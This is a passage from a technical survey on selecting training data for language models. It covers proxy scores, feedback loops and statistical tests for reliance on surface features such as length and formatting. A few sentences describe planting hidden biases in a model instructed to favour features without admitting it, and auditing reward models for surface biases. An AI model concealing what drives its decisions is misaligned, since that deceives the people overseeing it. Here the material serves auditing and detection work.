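Lognormal and power-law errors are subexponential, but normal errors are not. Kwa and colleagues also proved a converse for independent errors with very light tails, where P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows. With such errors, if V has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average V of the selected items rises without limit as selection gets stricter. This second theorem covers the normal example.

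Independence between error and quality is a strong assumption because it guarantees that selection is never worse on average than a random draw. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows this by noting that, for any fixed error, the cutoff removes only the items with the lowest V. Without independence, light-tailed error does not ensure that average quality rises without limit as selection gets stricter. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal, and the selector scores every document exactly except those within one standard deviation of the average, whose scores have a normal error with variance 4. Under very strict selection, nearly all the kept documents come from that middle group, so their average quality cannot settle above 1. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) constructs a case in which the average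 of the goal falls without limit, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal.

In web text, the scorer's errors seem likely to depend on page quality. People who want a poor page to rank well in search engines have a reason to work on its layout and keywords, so the errors may be largest among the worst pages.

These theorems describe what happens as the cutoff goes to infinity, and a real retention rate may be far from that limit. In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed, where both the goal and the error had power-law tails, the score and the goal became negatively correlated only once the selector kept about one candidate in four million. For a bounded goal with power-law errors, the problem appears at much higher retention rates. Their rough rule for such cases is that a score with a 0.9 correlation with the goal should not be used to select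 less than about half of the candidates, and that selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are trained to grade chatbot answers, and found score distributions mostly consistent with light tails. This suggests that the two models' errors are also light-tailed, but the errors of web-text classifiers might not be.

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) directly tested the effect of stricter filtering. Gao filtered Common Crawl with a classifier trained to recognize text like OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages, and varied the share of discarded documents from 41% to 93%. Every training set was 40 GB, so stricter filtering did not mean less data. The average accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models across 13 tasks rose and then fell as filtering became stricter, though several tasks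 showed no clear trend.

Gao attributes the decline to Goodhart's law, because the filter selected on a proxy that contains error. Independent, normally distributed error alone cannot explain the decline, because average quality would have kept rising as the filter became stricter. A loss of variety is a better-supported explanation. The share of text resembling books stayed roughly level until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply, and text resembling medical abstracts declined even earlier. Losing variety can make a training set less useful even if each document in it is good. With other selectors, the decline may not begin at the same retention rate. Nait Saada and colleagues argue that classifier filtering helps mainly by favouring documents far from the bulk of low-quality text. In some of their experiments, the filtered data were better for training than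 the high-quality reference set.

### How the feature can reach the next selector

A selected subset can influence later selection if developers use it as the positive examples for a new classifier. In the normal example, suppose they train a second classifier to tell the kept 10% from the rest. If it can measure q and a exactly, it does best by ranking documents by 0.6q + 0.8a, so it relies on formatting as much as the first selector does.

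Reliance on formatting grows if quality is harder to measure. Suppose the second classifier measures a exactly but has a noisy estimate r of quality, with an independent normal error of variance 1. Since half of the variation in r is noise, the best prediction of q is r/2, and the classifier ranks documents by 0.3r + 0.8a. A third classifier, trained on the second one's selections and with a new error in r, ranks documents by 0.15r + 0.8a. Each classifier selects the top 10% of a fresh pool with the original distribution.

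| Selector | Average quality | Average formatting |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.05 | 1.40 |
| Second | 0.58 | 1.55 |
| Third | 0.32 | 1.70 |

If the second and third classifiers made identical errors on every document, the drift would stop at the second.

The arithmetic doesn't show how often these assumptions hold, and two of them need evidence. One is that real classifiers pick up surface features from the texts chosen to train them. The other is that developers train new selectors on the output of old ones.

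Search models provide good evidence that a scorer can learn to favor a surface feature from its training data. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports an experiment on Contriever, a model that ranks passages by relevance to a query. After fine-tuning on a human-written collection, Contriever strongly favored human-written passages (+96.4 on the study's relative scale). After fine-tuning on a version of the same collection written by a language model, it favored machine-written passages instead (−49.7). Ordinary relevance labels can have a similar effect. According to *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), relevant and irrelevant passages in standard datasets differ in fluency and in how specific their vocabulary is, and machine-written text differs from human text in matching ways.

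The second assumption also has some support. *MiniCPM4* (2025) and *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) describe a filtering pipeline that retrains its quality classifier over several iterations on documents labelled by the previous version. The second iteration improved results on two Chinese benchmarks, so repeated retraining is not necessarily harmful. The developers also chose their initial examples partly for their effect on trained language models, which adds information from outside the classifier.

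A feedback loop can also form when a model trained on selected data generates some of the next candidates. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed this case for linear regression. In each round, the model generates data, a fixed filter rejects examples that disagree too much with its estimate θ_c of the true parameters, and the model trains on the rest. If the number of accepted examples grows without limit, the model converges to θ_c, even if θ_c is wrong. A stricter filter changes only the speed of convergence.

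A somewhat biased filter can still help for a while because it removes noise. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Yi and colleagues started from a model trained on 500 real images and kept the top 10% of its generated images for each digit. After 40 rounds, the best model's distance from real images on a standard measure was 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a model trained on 60,000 real images. With weaker filters, the model stopped improving early or got worse. For generative models more generally, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated training on curated outputs maximizes the expected value of the curator's score, and its image experiments show the score's biases growing. Such a loop has been observed in image-text data, where similarity filters favour images with their captions printed in them and models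 trained on the filtered data learn the same preference.

Fresh human data can limit the drift. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models that label part of their own future training data. Each round includes m new human-labelled examples and k model-labelled ones. If each round of training adds a bias of at most δ, the total bias stays below δ(m + k)/m, however many rounds follow. With 80% model-labelled data, that limit is 5δ.

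How a model generates its outputs also affects how much a feature is amplified. Taori and Hashimoto had a language model complete sentences for 13 rounds and used the number of quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model sampled from its predicted probabilities, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per completion. When it searched for the most probable completion, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the estimated bound. Taking the most probable output resembles a cutoff because it turns a moderate preference into an all-or-nothing choice.

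A loop is hard to notice if developers evaluate the final model with the same score that filtered its data. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes this problem with Perspective, a toxicity classifier that researchers used both to filter training text and to grade the resulting models. The filter disproportionately removed text connected with some communities, which left models worse at understanding those communities. Grading the models with Perspective could not reveal the loss, since the same errors affected both steps.

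## Tests on scores and selected examples

Developers can check whether a score relies on a surface feature before training on the selected data. Some tests need only the pool and its scores, while others require rerunning the selector on altered documents. Each test can mislead in a different way, so a convincing case usually combines several.

### Association across the pool

The easiest test to run measures how closely the score follows a surface feature. The tester takes a random sample of the whole pool, including documents below the cutoff, measures features such as length or the number of headings, and calculates the rank correlation of each feature with the score. Rank correlation suits selectors because it uses only the order of the documents, which also determines which ones land in the top 10%. In the earlier example where s = 0.6q + 0.8a, the rank correlation between score and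 formatting is 0.79.

A single correlation can miss a score that favours medium-length documents, so it helps to plot the average score at each level of the feature. *MIRA* (2026) reports such a plot for four selectors, using up to 1,000 records from each 10,000-token length range. Scores based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, dropped sharply as length increased. Scores from DSIR, which favours text resembling a target collection, were high for short records and fell steeply for very long ones. *MIRA* concludes that length partly shapes both scores. However, many of the longest records were logs of AI agents at work, so they also differed from the short ones in content.

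Another version of the test compares the selected examples with a random draw. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) does this for pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred answer was the shorter one in 40.3% of the pool. Among the 10% of pairs with the highest influence scores, that share was 80.6% when the scores were computed with TracIn, 57.2% with influence functions and 45.3% with TRAK. All three methods therefore selected short preferred answers more often than a random draw would, but TracIn may favour some other property that tends to accompany them.

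Web classifiers may also rely on length. In *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), random documents averaged about 3,500 characters, while those selected by DCLM's classifier averaged 2,500 and those selected by FineWeb-Edu's averaged 5,100. Both classifiers are meant to find good text, so their opposite skews in length are a reason to test this feature further.

If people have rated the quality of a sample, the tester can compare documents within strata, groups with the same value of the surface feature. An equivalent method is to compare the selected subset with a matched control, a random subset with the same distribution of the feature. The table applies this to the pool of 1,000 documents from the first section, where half of the formatted documents are good but only 40 of the 680 unformatted ones are.

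| Selector | Good documents in its selection | In a random draw | In a matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all formatted documents | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Keeps all good documents | 100% | 20% | 41% |

The formatting selector's advantage disappears when the comparison holds formatting fixed, but the content-based selector keeps most of its advantage. If a selector does no better than its matched control, its selection contains no more good documents than the matched feature alone would predict. The selector may still be using something else that correlates with that feature, such as the site a page came from.

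Strata can also reveal patterns that a pooled figure hides. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) used language models to judge how sycophantic the answers of Google's Gemini models were. Across 1,200 answers, the rank correlation between length and the sycophancy score was only 0.178, but it was 0.548 for prompts in the "Authority Pressure" category and −0.163 for those in "Egotistical Validation". The judges may reward length, or sycophantic answers may take more words. The paper points out that a judge biased by length alone would show a positive correlation in every category, but it cannot separate the two explanations without answers of equal length.

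Regression extends the comparison to several features at once. The tester regresses the score on the quality ratings and all the measured surface features, so that each coefficient compares documents that are alike in all the other ratings and features. Including the features together matters because the effect of one can hide the effect of another. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the solutions selected by log-probability were shorter overall (about 9,800 tokens, against 15,400 for the rest), even though the score rose with total length, because step length had a stronger effect.

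Noisy ratings seriously weaken this method. Suppose quality and formatting have a correlation of 0.5 across the pool, and a selector measures quality exactly and ignores formatting. With perfect ratings, the regression gives formatting a coefficient of 0. If the ratings contain independent error with the same variance as quality, the coefficients are 0.43 for the ratings and 0.29 for formatting. Formatting helps predict the variation in quality that the ratings miss, so the selector appears to rely on a feature it never uses.

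### Overlap with a trivial selector

A trivial selector ranks documents by a single surface feature, such as length. If it picks mostly the same documents as the real selector, the real one may be doing little more than measuring that feature. The usual statistic for this comparison is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of documents that both selectors keep divided by the number that at least one keeps.

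Two unrelated selectors also agree on some documents by chance. If each keeps a fraction k of the pool, a fraction k² is expected to be kept by both and 2k − k² by at least one. The expected overlap, which is the first fraction divided by the second, is k²/(2k − k²) = k/(2 − k). The other columns below give the expected overlap when the score and the feature are correlated and both are normally distributed.

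| Retention rate | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 66% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 19% | 39% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 6.9% | 23% |

An overlap of 23% can therefore be a stronger sign than one of 50%, so testers should report the chance level beside every figure. They should also allow for random variation. When two unrelated selectors each keep 1,000 documents from a pool of 10,000, they share 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 9, so an overlap of 82 to 118 documents could easily be due to chance.

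Even two runs of the same selector may not overlap completely. Jia, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively*, scored examples by how little the instruction helps a model predict the answer. They recalculated the scores after one pass of fine-tuning and found that 55.31% of the examples in the new top 5% had not been in the original one. The Jaccard overlap between the two sets is therefore 29%, compared with 2.6% by chance. If 29% is the ceiling, an overlap of 15% with a trivial selector would be substantial.

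A high overlap is as ambiguous as a correlation. If quality and formatting correlate at 0.5, a selector that measures only quality will overlap with the most heavily formatted documents at nearly four times the chance level. A selector that favours medium lengths or combines several weak surface features can rely on those features and still show a low overlap. Researchers sometimes compare trained models instead. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports that training on the longest 10% of answer pairs worked much less well than training on its own selection, and cites this as a sign that its method does not simply choose long answers. Counting the pairs shared by the two selections would have tested that more directly.

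### Edits in both directions

A counterfactual edit changes a surface feature of a document and leaves the target property unchanged. Scoring both versions tests directly whether a method relies on the feature, since a change in score cannot come from correlations elsewhere in the pool. Language models can easily produce thousands of edits, but they often change other things as well. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reward models.

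Their solution is to rewrite each text twice. Let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of text y in which the feature is present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0). For a text that already has the feature, the estimated effect on the score is

s(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − s(Re(y, 0)).

For a text without the feature, it is

s(Re(y, 1)) − s(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Both versions in each comparison have gone through the language model, so side effects such as corrected spelling tend to cancel out.

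To check the method, the researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. Typos lower the reward, but the first letter should have no effect. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When the language model rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite, which began with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate of zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more biased as typos became more frequent, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

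The bias cancels if the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and simply add to the score. The first condition fails if, for example, a language model invents facts when it adds headings but leaves the facts alone when it removes them. Using the correction, Reber and colleagues estimated a much smaller effect of length for several leading reward models than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested, so much of the apparent length bias may have come from correlations in the evaluation data.

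The two directions should be reported separately because their effects can differ. Adding headings to plain documents shows how many poor pages could pass the cutoff if their layout changed, while removing headings from formatted documents shows how many good pages pass only because of their layout.

Another useful control is a sham edit, which rewrites the text but leaves the surface feature unchanged. Suppose reformatting 1,000 documents moves 70 from rejected to kept and 10 from kept to rejected. McNemar's test uses only the documents whose outcome changed, and its statistic is (70 − 10)²/(70 + 10) = 45, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. If the sham edit moves 30 documents from rejected to kept and 20 the other way, the statistic is 2, so there is little sign that rewriting by itself helps documents pass. To isolate the effect of formatting, the tester can apply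 the same test to the reformatted and sham versions of each document. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote text only into Wikipedia style and had no sham edit, so the higher scores could partly reflect general polishing by the language model.

Neither control helps if the edit changes the target property, so people should rate a sample of both versions for that property without knowing which is which. Checks like this can rule out many edits. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to inspect the edits planned for a search for hidden biases, and the model rejected 42% of the candidate features because their edits also changed something else.

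### Partial input

A partial-input test removes a document's content and keeps its surface. The tester might shuffle the words, or replace every sentence with neutral filler under the original headings, and then run the selector on the result. The statistic is the rank correlation between the new and original scores, or the overlap between the two selections. If s = 0.6q + 0.8a, an input that preserves a but gives no information about q produces scores that correlate at 0.80 with the originals.

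To learn about a selector, the tester must give the partial input to the selector itself. The hypothesis-only baselines in natural language inference were new classifiers, so they tested the data and not an existing model. *VDiff-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can identify the difference between two images, has a similar baseline that chooses among the written answers by their capitalization and punctuation, without the images. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a test of existing image classifiers, in which researchers ranked the frequency bands of images by their importance to the classifier and then tested that classifier with only the top 5%.

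A high correlation between the original and shuffled scores shows that surface features are enough to reproduce most of the ranking. But shuffled words still reveal a document's topic, which may be a legitimate part of the target property. A classifier that only counts words will give a document the same score after shuffling, even if word counts are a good guide to quality. A low correlation is also hard to interpret, because shuffled text is unlike anything in normal training data. A selector that relies on headings in ordinary documents could respond unpredictably when the text below them is nonsense.

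### Planted features

Each of these tests can give a wrong answer, so it helps to try them first on a case with a known answer. The typos in reviews that began with a vowel were one such case. In another, Reber and colleagues tested a sentiment classifier, whose output should barely depend on review length. They drew sets of 9,374 film reviews, with long reviews more likely to be positive in each successive set. As this correlation grew, the plain comparison of long and short reviews changed greatly and the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

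Testers can also make the selector rely on formatting deliberately, by adding a small multiple of a formatting measure to each document's score, to find out how weak the reliance must be before a test misses it. For paired edits, the smallest average change that a test at the 5% level will detect 80% of the time is about 2.8σ/√n, where n is the number of documents and σ is the standard deviation of the score changes. With σ = 0.5, this limit is 0.044 for 1,000 documents and about 0.31 for 20, so a null result from only 20 documents is weak evidence that the selector doesn't rely on the feature.

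Arcuschin and colleagues planted 40 biases in Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model, by instructing it to favour or disfavour a feature without admitting it. Their method detected 85% of these biases and identified the direction correctly each time. The six misses came from a filter that discards any feature the model cites as a reason for its decision, and an audit of a selector would not need this filter. However, planted features are often more conspicuous than natural ones, so the detection rate may be lower for real proxies.

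### Finding proxies that nobody listed

Every test so far requires someone to name the feature first. To find features they didn't expect, developers can compare the selected and rejected documents for systematic differences. One way is to use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild another model's internal activations from a small number of active features. Many of these features respond to a recognizable concept, and a language model can label them by reading text that does and does not activate them.

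Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on the activations of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They counted how many documents in each of two datasets activated each feature, then listed the features with the largest differences in frequency. They tested this on film descriptions of different genres and on answers written in different tones, comparing the top five features with the true difference. A language model scored each match as 1 for the same, 0.5 for related and 0 for unrelated. Scores averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones.

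The method can also find pairs of features that occur together unexpectedly. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts, including Croatian texts full of emojis, in a collection of 1,000. The autoencoder features revealed the planted combinations, while a language model that read the collection directly found them only on some attempts, depending on the order of the documents. In real fine-tuning data, the researchers found that specially formatted mathematics problems occurred with answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct", a pattern that few people would think to test for. Only 61,521 of the features had labels, perhaps because the autoencoder's developer had removed many features related to harmful content, so the search still has gaps.

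A developer who has a score or decision for each document can search for the features that predict it. Movva, Peng and colleagues did this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025) for outcomes such as clicks on headlines and restaurant ratings. They used a regression that gives most features a weight of zero, and a language model described the others. Of 60 descriptions, 45 were significant predictors, compared with at most 24 for any of the three other methods they tested.

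A feature may predict selection better than its description does, because the description can be inaccurate. Movva and colleagues derived a bound on this loss. Let Y be 1 for a selected document and 0 for a rejected one, Z show whether the feature is active, and Ẑ show whether the description applies. Define S(Z) as |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|, the difference in selection rates. Then

S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − (1 − min{precision, recall}) / min{P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0)},

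where precision and recall measure how well the description and the feature coincide. If an active feature raises the selection rate by 40 points, the description matches it with 90% precision and recall, and each applies to 5% of documents, the described property must change the selection rate by at least 29 points.

General-purpose autoencoders may lack a feature that the selector uses. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by training the autoencoder on the classifier's own activations and ranking its features by how they relate to the classifier's predictions and errors. To compare two sets of images, *LatentDiff* (2026) combines autoencoder features with an estimate of how much more common each kind of image is in one set than in the other.

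Text length can distort these comparisons because longer texts activate more features. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.92 between length and the number of active features in one set of fine-tuning data. A selector that prefers long documents will therefore appear to prefer hundreds of unrelated concepts. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) proposes choosing features while holding known variables fixed, which could include length. Training an autoencoder with a different random seed also often produces a different set of features, as *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes, so it is worth repeating the search with a second autoencoder.

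### Descriptions written by language models

Language models can also describe the differences directly. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) showed a language model about 20 pairs of answers, one from an original model and one from a modified version, and asked it to describe how they differed. A second language model used the description to guess which model wrote each new answer. The researchers accepted a description only if these guesses were significantly better than chance after correcting for the number of descriptions. A developer could audit a selector in the same way by comparing selected and rejected documents on the same topic.

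Pope and colleagues measured accuracy by instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personality traits and comparing it with the unmodified model. In every run, at least one accepted description named the trait. Although 98.8% of the groups of prompts produced an accepted description, only 65% produced one that named the trait. The others mostly gave related but vaguer differences. A description can therefore pass a held-out test and still miss the cause. It may also combine several differences, because additional clues make the source easier to guess. False alarms seem to be less of a problem. When the modified model had only been trained to forget the Harry Potter books, the method accepted none of 135 descriptions from personality questions.

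Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read 30 job, 30 loan and 30 university applications and suggest features that might influence each type of decision. They then tested each feature directly by editing between 766 and 2,500 applications, stopping early if the result was clear. More formal writing raised the loan approval rate by 3.3 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B and 4.4 points for Gemma 3 27B, a preference that earlier manual studies had not covered. Results varied somewhat across five random seeds, with the search finding a gender effect every time and an English proficiency effect four times. The search cannot find a feature that the language model never proposes.

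Searches of reward models have also found odd surface preferences. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) used a language model to repeatedly propose and refine candidate biases, and found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours answers with redundant spacing. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six candidate biases in another reward model from explanations of just 50 pairs of answers, after discarding explanations that failed a counterfactual check.

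### Confirming what a search finds

A search through thousands of features will produce false discoveries unless the tester corrects for the number of tests. Testing 61,521 features at the 5% level would give about 3,076 significant results even if the selector had chosen documents at random. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which here requires a p-value below about 8 × 10^(−7). It limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, but it can miss small effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Pope and colleagues used, is designed to keep the expected share of false discoveries below a chosen level q. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i for which p_i ≤ iq/m, and counts every result up to that rank as significant.

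The tester should also confirm the results on documents not used in the search, because otherwise a chance pattern that suggested a feature would also count as evidence for it. This is easier when the feature list is fixed in advance. For example, *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) gets its features from an autoencoder trained on an external dataset, then applies formal tests to the data of interest.

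The size of a difference matters as well as its statistical significance. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) measures how often a description applies to held-out data and how often it identifies the right source when it applies. A feature that identifies the right source 95% of the time but occurs in 1% of documents may affect the training set less than one that is right 65% of the time and occurs in half of them.

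Many of these accuracy figures depend on language models as graders. In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026), a language model and a human annotator gave the same score to 80.3% of more than 1,000 proposed differences between sets of images. Developers should read at least some of the documents before accepting a label.

### The order of the tests

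Tests with planted features should come first, because a null result means little until the tester knows how small an effect the tests can detect. Tests of association and overlap come next, since the scores they need already exist. The search for unlisted features can use half of the same documents, with the other half reserved for confirmation. A partial-input test then gives a rough idea of how much of the ranking surface features can reproduce. Edits take the most work, because each feature needs its own instructions, sham edit and quality check, so they should come last. They should cover the features that earlier tests flagged and a few obvious ones that showed no correlation with the score.

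That last group matters because a selector can rely on a feature that its scores don't correlate with. The content-based selector in the first section showed the opposite case, since it favoured formatted documents without relying on formatting. Suppose again that quality and formatting have a correlation of 0.5, with both measured in standard deviations, but the selector now uses s = q − 0.5a, which penalizes formatting. Its score is uncorrelated with formatting because the penalty exactly offsets the higher average quality of formatted documents. If both features are normally distributed, its overlap with the most heavily formatted documents is also at the chance level. Yet an edit that adds one standard deviation of formatting lowers the score by 0.5.

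## Tests that retrain models

To find out whether a score's reliance on a surface feature does harm, developers need to train models on different selections from the same pool and compare the results. The selections should be the same size and every model should get the same training budget, so that only the choice of data differs.

### Four comparisons

Comparing the selector with a random draw shows whether selection helps at all. A trivial selector that uses only the surface feature shows how much of the benefit that feature can produce alone. A control matched to the feature's distribution in the selected data shows whether the selector adds anything beyond that distribution. Ranking by the selector's score with the feature's contribution removed shows whether the feature was helping or hurting.

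The earlier score s = 0.6q + 0.8a shows why comparing with a random draw isn't enough. Let quality q and formatting a be independent, and let each method keep 10% of the pool. Suppose the usefulness of a training set is its average quality minus c times its average formatting.

| Training set | Usefulness if formatting is harmless (c = 0) | Usefulness if formatting does harm (c = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
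| Random draw | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial selector (most formatting) | 0 | −1.32 |
| Matched control | 0 | −1.05 |
| Selector | 1.05 | 0 |
| Selector with formatting removed | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The selector beats the matched control by 1.05 in both columns. Their training sets have the same formatting and differ only in quality, so this gap reflects quality, even though the selector only ties with a random draw in the last column. The gap between the matched control and the random draw measures the effect of formatting.

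The next table gives the likeliest reading of some common patterns, provided that the differences are larger than the noise between training runs.

| Selector vs random | Selector vs trivial | Selector vs matched | Effect of removing the feature | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Same | Same | Drops to the random level | The feature, or something that accompanies it, produces the whole gain |
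| Better | Better | Better | Little change | Any reliance does little harm |
| Better | Better | Better | Improves | The selector is useful, but reliance reduces the gain |
| Same or worse | Better | Better | Improves | Harm from the feature cancels the useful part of the score |
| Same | Same | Same | Little change | The choice of data makes no detectable difference in this test |

Even in the first row, the feature is not necessarily a spurious proxy, because its link to the target property may also hold in later use.

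In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the gain from the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers comes from the mix of topics and formats they select. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and comment sections, and measured the mix in each classifier's selection. They then drew random pages in the same proportions as a matched control and trained models with 1 billion parameters. Average accuracy on nine tasks was 51.6% with a plain random draw, 53.8% with the control matched to FineWeb-Edu's selection and 54.2% with the selection itself, so the mix reproduced about 84% of the gain. For DCLM's classifier, the matched control reached 52.8% and the selection 55.1%, so the mix reproduced only about 35%. These results suggest that FineWeb-Edu's classifier gained little from its choice of individual pages within each group. The 84%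 is not evidence of a spurious proxy, because a developer may well want more pages about science.

### Removing a feature from a score

The simplest way to remove a feature's contribution is to residualize the score. The tester fits s = b₀ + b₁a + e across the pool and ranks documents by the residual e, the part of the score that the feature does not predict. In the example above, the residual is 0.6q, which ranks documents in exact order of quality.

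Residualizing can also remove information about quality from the score. Suppose quality (q) and formatting (a) are correlated at 0.5, and the selector measures quality exactly. The regression then gives b₁ = 0.5, and the new score, q − 0.5a, penalizes formatting. At 10% retention, average quality falls from 1.75 to 1.52. If a model gets worse after residualization, that is therefore weak evidence that the feature was useful.

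If people have rated the quality of a sample, the tester can include the ratings in the regression and subtract only the part that the regression attributes to the feature. With perfect ratings, this leaves the accurate selector unchanged. With ratings as noisy as those in the earlier regression example, it wrongly subtracts 0.29a, but average quality falls only to 1.69.

A straight-line fit can also fail to remove all of the reliance. If scores vary more among long documents than among short ones, long documents will still be overrepresented at the top of the ranking after the regression. Ranking documents within groups of similar length and keeping the same fraction of each group avoids this. Wang and colleagues, who found the bias towards long reasoning steps, developed a correction for step length.

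Wettig and colleagues also ranked pages within groups, but they sized the groups to suit two benchmarks instead of matching the pool's proportions. With that mix, models trained on random pages averaged 54.6% accuracy, while those trained on the top pages from FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers averaged 56.2% and 56.1%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier added 1.6 points within this fixed mix, compared with 0.4 in the matched control. Either its contribution depends on the mix or one of the two figures is noisy.

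### Selectors that fail to beat a random draw

In *DSDM*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Madry (2024) used a classifier and, separately, DSIR to select text from C4, a filtered web crawl, for its similarity to Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText. They then trained models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the selected text. Neither method beat random selection. For the largest model, accuracy across 15 benchmarks averaged 36.3% with random text, 35.6% with the classifier and 35.2% with DSIR. Results varied widely between tasks. Compared with random text, DSIR scored 6 points higher on a test of missing words in children's books but 12.5 points lower on a test of matching brackets.

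Engstrom and colleagues suggest that selecting text for its similarity to a fixed source makes the data cleaner but less diverse. Their own method, which estimates how each example affects the loss on chosen tasks, reached 38.3%.

A replication with larger models supports the result for Wikipedia but not for every trusted source. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used a different similarity method to select training text for models with 7 billion parameters. Average accuracy on ten benchmarks was 56.0% without selection and 55.9% with text similar to Wikipedia. Text similar to GitHub code lowered accuracy to 52.3%, while text similar to a mixture of chatbot instructions and Reddit explanations raised it to 60.2%. Text similar to a collection of mathematics questions did about as well, at 60.4%. The question-and-answer format of these last two sources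 may explain part of the gain, since the benchmarks also consist of questions, but text similar to the question site StackExchange reached only 56.3%.

The early evidence on fine-tuning data comes from *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024), which fine-tuned LLaMA 7B in more than 60 combinations of dataset, selector and number of examples. The selectors included grades from a language model, IFD (a difficulty score that is high when the question does little to help a model predict the answer), and a trivial selector that keeps the longest answers. On AlpacaEval, where a language model chooses between two answers, the only selector that consistently beat random draws was DEITA, which combines a learned quality score with a check that avoids similar examples. IFD was the best selector when choosing 5,000 examples from Dolly, a human-written dataset, but the worst when choosing 10,000.

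Ivison, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025). They selected 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million and averaged the results on seven tasks. Random selection scored 47.5 when it took equal numbers from each source, as far as the sources allowed. Only two selectors beat it. The better one, RDS+, scored 50.9. It compares a language model's internal representation of each candidate with those of examples from the target tasks.

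Whether a selector beats random selection can depend on which random baseline is used. A plain random draw from the same pool scored only 44.5, because two sources supplied most of the examples. One selector scored 45.3, which is above this baseline but below the other one.

RDS+ also had an advantage because it was given examples from the evaluation tasks. When Ivison and colleagues instead gave it examples from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chatbot prompts, it still scored 50.4. With a newer pool and model, though, RDS+ with Arena Hard examples scored 67.3, well below the 74.7 of a balanced random draw. The success of RDS+ therefore depends partly on how well its examples match the evaluation.

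*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) more recently found a similar pattern with selectors that, like RDS+, start from examples of the target task. These often beat random draws when choosing 500 or 1,000 examples, but random draws often matched or beat many of them as the number grew towards 10,000. The ranking of the selectors also changed with the pool. In some cases, even the best selector did not improve on the original model without fine-tuning. That model belongs in the comparison too, because a selector can beat a random draw just by choosing data that harms performance less.

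Under simplifying assumptions, Nayak and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the advantage that the subset closest to the target examples has over a random draw. One term in the bound shrinks in proportion to B^(−1/d), where B is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions in their representation. With the 8,192 dimensions in their illustration, going from 500 to 10,000 examples shrinks this term by only 0.04%. The formula therefore doesn't explain why random draws caught up so quickly, unless the data effectively vary in far fewer dimensions.

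Loss of variety is a more likely cause, as it was for the decline in Gao's filtering experiment. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) compared five difficulty scores with random draws on three question-answering datasets, and random draws often did best. They divided each dataset into clusters of similar examples and measured how far each selection departed from the full dataset's distribution across clusters. Selections that departed further tended to have lower accuracy, with correlations from −0.71 to −0.90. Selecting one example from each cluster did about as well as a random draw. A control matched on topic or cluster helps separate loss of variety from reliance on a spurious proxy.

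### Removal tests
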